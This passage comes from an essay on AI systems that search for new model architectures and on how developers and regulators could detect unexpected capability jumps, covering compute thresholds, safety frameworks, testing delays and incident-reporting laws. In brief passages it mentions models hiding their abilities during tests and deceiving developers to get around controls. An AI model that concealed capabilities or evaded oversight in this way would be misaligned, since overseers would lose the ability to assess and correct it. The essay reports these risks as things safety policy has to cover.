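Few of the ideas were new. A language model attributed 48.6 per cent of the parts of the best 105 designs to published research, 44.8 per cent to lessons from ASI-Arch's own experiments, and 6.6 per cent to original ideas. The original share was higher, at 10.4 per cent, among the less successful designs. One would expect this from a search that rewards small, reliable gains.

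### A team of sixteen AI researchers

A later project tried to make the search more varied. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra as researchers, each with notes on a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. They shared their results but kept private records of their own work. To decide who should propose the next experiment, the system gave each researcher a score of roughly

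average recent reward + *c* × √(log(total trials) / own trials),

where *c* sets how much to favour researchers who have had few chances. After 64 trials, the second part is twice as large for a researcher with four trials as for one with 16.

In 80 rounds, the team found Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), which adds a second memory to an existing design, GDN2. The second memory holds information useful for every question about the text. It learns from each error first, and the main memory then corrects what remains. Perplexity in the table measures how unsure a model is about what comes next. A perplexity of 16 is like choosing among 16 equally likely options.

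| Measure | GDN2, 150 million parameters | CFDN, 150 million | GDN2, 1.3 billion | CFDN, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense questions correct | 43.60% | 43.29% | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Finding facts planted in a text | 25.79% | 29.76% | 66.86% | 67.29% |

CFDN modestly beat GDN2 on all three measures at the larger size. Its lead in finding planted facts shrank from about 4 points at the smaller size to 0.4, while on common-sense questions it went from slightly behind to almost 2 points ahead. Two sizes are too few to tell whether CFDN's advantage depends on scale.

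The way the team found CFDN fits Lehman and Stanley's argument quite well. One AI researcher changed the order in which the two memories learned, which improved text prediction but made reasoning and retrieval worse. Another noticed the trade-off and reversed the order, which produced CFDN. A search that scored only text prediction found a different design that was much better on one prediction test but worse on the other measures. When Liu and colleagues removed the researchers' different backgrounds, the search stopped improving after round 22, whereas the full team found CFDN in round 68. They ran each version only once, though, so luck could explain part of the difference.

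Simpler systems follow the goal more closely. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an AI agent makes one change to a model's training program, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. This loop takes little compute, but it cannot go through a worse design to reach a better one, and it misses any gain that appears only with longer training.

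These systems mostly find refinements. After 101 experiments, the agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) had adjusted some training settings, added a normalisation step and increased the number of layers from 12 to 14. Other systems search for a better optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. *OPTScientist* (2026) reports an optimiser that beat Muon, a strong existing one, in the paper's own tests. In *CliffSearch* (2026), one version of the search still selected Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from.

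### Research taste

People often say that AI can carry out experiments but lacks the judgement to choose them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments for every participant. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours.

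Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two of them attempt each problem, and took the best attempt as the standard. They measured a model's efficiency by dividing the hours of experiments behind the expert's result by the hours the model needed to match it. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would need about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the expert's experiments. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

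The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no clear acceleration. The models have therefore recently improved more at reaching good results sooner than at reaching much better ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted. It used four categories: tuning a known method, combining known methods, changing part of a known method, and inventing something with no precedent. It found no inventions among these solutions, but it found none among the human experts' solutions either, so the problems may not require one. An advance can also be important without being an invention in this sense. The transformer, for example, combined familiar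 ideas.

The clear scoring made the problems easier than much real research. On four of them, hiding the scoring method cut the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. TasteVal also gives researchers their problems, so it does not test whether a model can choose one worth solving.

Skill at making that choice is hard to measure even in people. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those answers only 77 per cent of the time.

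### Whether any search has found a difference in kind

None of the architectures these systems found has clearly passed any of the three tests. CFDN and the ASI-Arch designs score slightly higher on tasks that earlier models could already do to some extent, which is not enough to pass the ability test. Linear attention's computation grows more slowly than a transformer's as texts get longer, but people had already designed it, and the searches kept that advantage without adding to it. There is also no evidence that the new models can learn anything their predecessors could not.

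AlphaEvolve's multiplication method passes the growth test against the method it replaced, since the saving keeps increasing with the size of the tables. This does not make the system that found it different in kind, and the same is true of OpenAI's later method. TasteVal measures how quickly a model gets results, and the best model it tested is roughly twice as efficient as the best experts. That efficiency is not a difference in kind, though it could bring one about sooner.

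A deliberate search can count as design even if nobody foresaw what it would find. Someone who tries every key on a ring opens the door on purpose, even without knowing which key will fit. CFDN was designed in this sense, because Liu and colleagues wanted better linear attention and built a search that found it. If CFDN had also turned out to have an ability nobody was looking for, that ability would have been a by-product.

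The success in the mazes was only partly intentional. Lehman and Stanley wanted robots that could reach the goal, but their algorithm rewarded robots only for stopping in new places, so reaching the goal was a by-product. An automated search for better AI could likewise produce a qualitative difference that its score does not measure, but someone would have to examine the design before the search discarded it.

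## What late recognition would mean for developers and regulators

Small tests can understate an advance and users can overlook one, so a developer may not know what a new model can do until after training. This need not be too late, because the model exists only inside the company at first, and staff usually use it in their own work before customers do. Much of the policy disagreement is about whether the time between training and release is long enough to act.

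### Whether to wait and see

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They compare humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff edge in fog. Engineers cannot tell in advance what a particular model will be able to do. Once AI systems can do all of AI research, development might get out of control inside one company, without any earlier event to alarm the public.

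*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues that even smooth progress would leave little time to respond, and compares it to bacteria that double every hour. If the bacteria fill a dish after 48 hours, they cover less than 1 per cent of it at hour 41. The book therefore proposes international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and a ban on publishing research into more efficient AI methods.

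This is a strong argument against waiting for a disaster before acting, but it is a poor guide to when to act. People could have made the same argument about GPT-2 in 2019, and if they had stopped then, they would have lost everything useful that later models have done. The argument also depends on the first serious mistake being irreversible. If people could recover from it, they could learn from mistakes as they have with most other technologies.

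Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI development to continue, but more slowly and with more testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, examine and restrain their models, and so is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His company profits from continuing, but that does not make his argument wrong. Its weak point is the assumption that tests will reveal a dangerous change while people can still respond, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

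The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have more time than either side supposes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and the slow adoption of those products by organisations. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, so they prefer strengthening society's defences to restricting who can build powerful models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they added that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable.

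Slow adoption would help even if nobody had foreseen the advance, whether it was planned or a by-product. But it offers less protection where few people have to change their habits. An AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Criminals can also adopt new tools quickly.

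Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection. They wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, and both sides agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Both therefore have the same reason to want outsiders to see what happens inside the laboratories.

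### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models face extra rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

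California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. If 10,000 chips each ran continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would reach the European threshold in about 12 days and the Californian one in about 116.

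None of the well-known advances discussed earlier came from a model above either line.

| Advance | Training compute | Share of the EU line | Share of the California line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% | 0.00002% |
| Learning from the prompt, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
| Self-checking, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 3% |

The DeepSeek figure is an estimate of the compute used to train the base model. It assumes about six operations per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning added only a small fraction to that. The other two comparisons are less fair because lawmakers chose the thresholds with later models in mind.

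A fixed compute threshold also catches fewer capable models each year as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, the range Genewein and colleagues cite, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take between about 5 × 10²² and 4 × 10²³ in three years.

However, a gain that grows with scale would be largest in the training runs that the law does cover. If a new design's advantage grew with compute as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would be about 13 times as large at 10²⁵ operations as at 10²¹. A rich developer that found such a design would also probably use it in its biggest model. Compute thresholds are therefore better at catching the first powerful model of a new kind than the cheaper models that follow.

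The training-compute thresholds also apply to models whose abilities arose as by-products, because training compute does not depend on what developers intended. Neither threshold counts the compute used to run a finished model, so both miss abilities that come from how people use it, such as through a better prompt or a large group of agents. The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold if it is as capable as those above it, but only after somebody notices the ability.

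### Named capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks rely on tests of what a model can do. A company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and decides which safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allowed the company to release a model that was well below the thresholds, or one that had passed a threshold if stronger safeguards were in place. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy's first version also committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

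Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of all its released models. The current version of the policy, 3.4, is dated 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). One of its thresholds concerns AI speeding up AI research, and an April change clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity.

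It can be hard to tell when a model has crossed even a named threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the research threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed between the crossing and the announcement, even though this was one of the abilities Anthropic watched most closely.

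Developers have no test or threshold for an ability that nobody has identified, so it cannot trigger any safeguards. They can add abilities to their lists of thresholds, but only after someone has thought of them. In 2025, Anthropic revised its list by splitting its threshold for AI research in two and adding one for helping state programmes develop weapons.

Describing an effect instead of a mechanism partly solves this problem. Anything that doubled the pace of AI progress would meet Anthropic's research threshold, whether it came from a new architecture, better memory or something with no name. But an effect may become measurable only some time after the ability that causes it appears, which is the delay Zinner's title refers to.

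Another solution is to make a general level of ability the trigger. After finding it harder to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2026). This covers unplanned abilities better than a list does, as long as the model with the new ability is also better by ordinary measures.

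### Testing in stages and before internal use

Staged scaling means increasing training in steps and testing after each one. Anthropic's first policy included a safety buffer, meant to give warning of a dangerous ability before models with six times as much effective compute were ready. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the buffer would give roughly nine months' warning. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

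Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale" and that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Staged testing would miss an ability that a model concealed during tests, even if the steps were small.

Changes other than an increase in compute should also trigger new tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy jumped when its developers doubled the permitted length of its responses, which a schedule based only on compute could easily have missed. Developers could rerun their tests after any substantial change to the training method, the tools a model can use or the length of its reasoning. These tests would need to include open-ended exploration, because an unplanned ability may not affect a standard score.

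Testing before release is too late if the danger comes from a developer's own use of a model. California's law covers part of this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic goes further by reviewing models before wide internal use, and since November 2026 it has also had an experimental waiting period. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

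Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times. On METR's latest trend, the length of task that models can complete grows by about 9 per cent in 14 days and by 46 to 77 per cent in 60 to 90 days, which suggests how far a company might fall behind if it waits and its rivals do not. Fourteen days is enough to run prepared tests but may not be enough to find an unexpected ability. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used part of the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Those fixes help even if nobody correctly predicts what the next model will do.

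### Rules that depend on intention

Some measures apply only to people who are trying to produce a breakthrough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A government could apply such a ban to a laboratory that announced superintelligence as its goal, but it would be much harder to apply to a company that wanted a better coding assistant and did not know that its next model would differ in kind.

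Anthropic's waiting period has a similar but smaller gap, because it restricts research *aimed* at greater capability. Work on making models cheaper or more reliable might fall outside the rule and still make them more capable, as happened with the transformer. Extending the waiting period to all internal uses would close the gap but also delay safety work.

### Reporting what has already happened

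Incident reporting does not require anyone to predict an ability. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include injuries caused by loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but a surprising, harmless ability would not count.

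After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government in a published letter what reporting requirements applied and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

Regulators could learn about by-products sooner if developers recorded what they expected a model to do before training it, then reported any large errors in those predictions. Independent evaluators would also help, particularly if they could follow up anything odd instead of running a fixed list of tests. Amodei wants American law to require evaluators with much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* earlier proposed that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

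### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain's government has based its latest proposal on one feared threshold. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. As the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), explains, he called this a tipping point and wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails:

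- people can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham was relying on advice from the government's AI Security Institute. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports the institute's view that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute does not regard this as certain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also sees "significant limitations" in existing safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

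The guardrails on openness and independent checks would apply to unplanned advances as well as planned ones. Intervening once AI goes wrong is harder to guarantee because it depends on methods the institute does not yet trust. None of the four guardrails includes a measure of how close the tipping point is. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and these could include such a measure.

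International agreement will be difficult because President Donald Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and dismissed the need for international guardrails. Burnham hopes the G20 will sign the compact in November 2027. If METR's latest trend continues until then, AI systems will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long as they can now.
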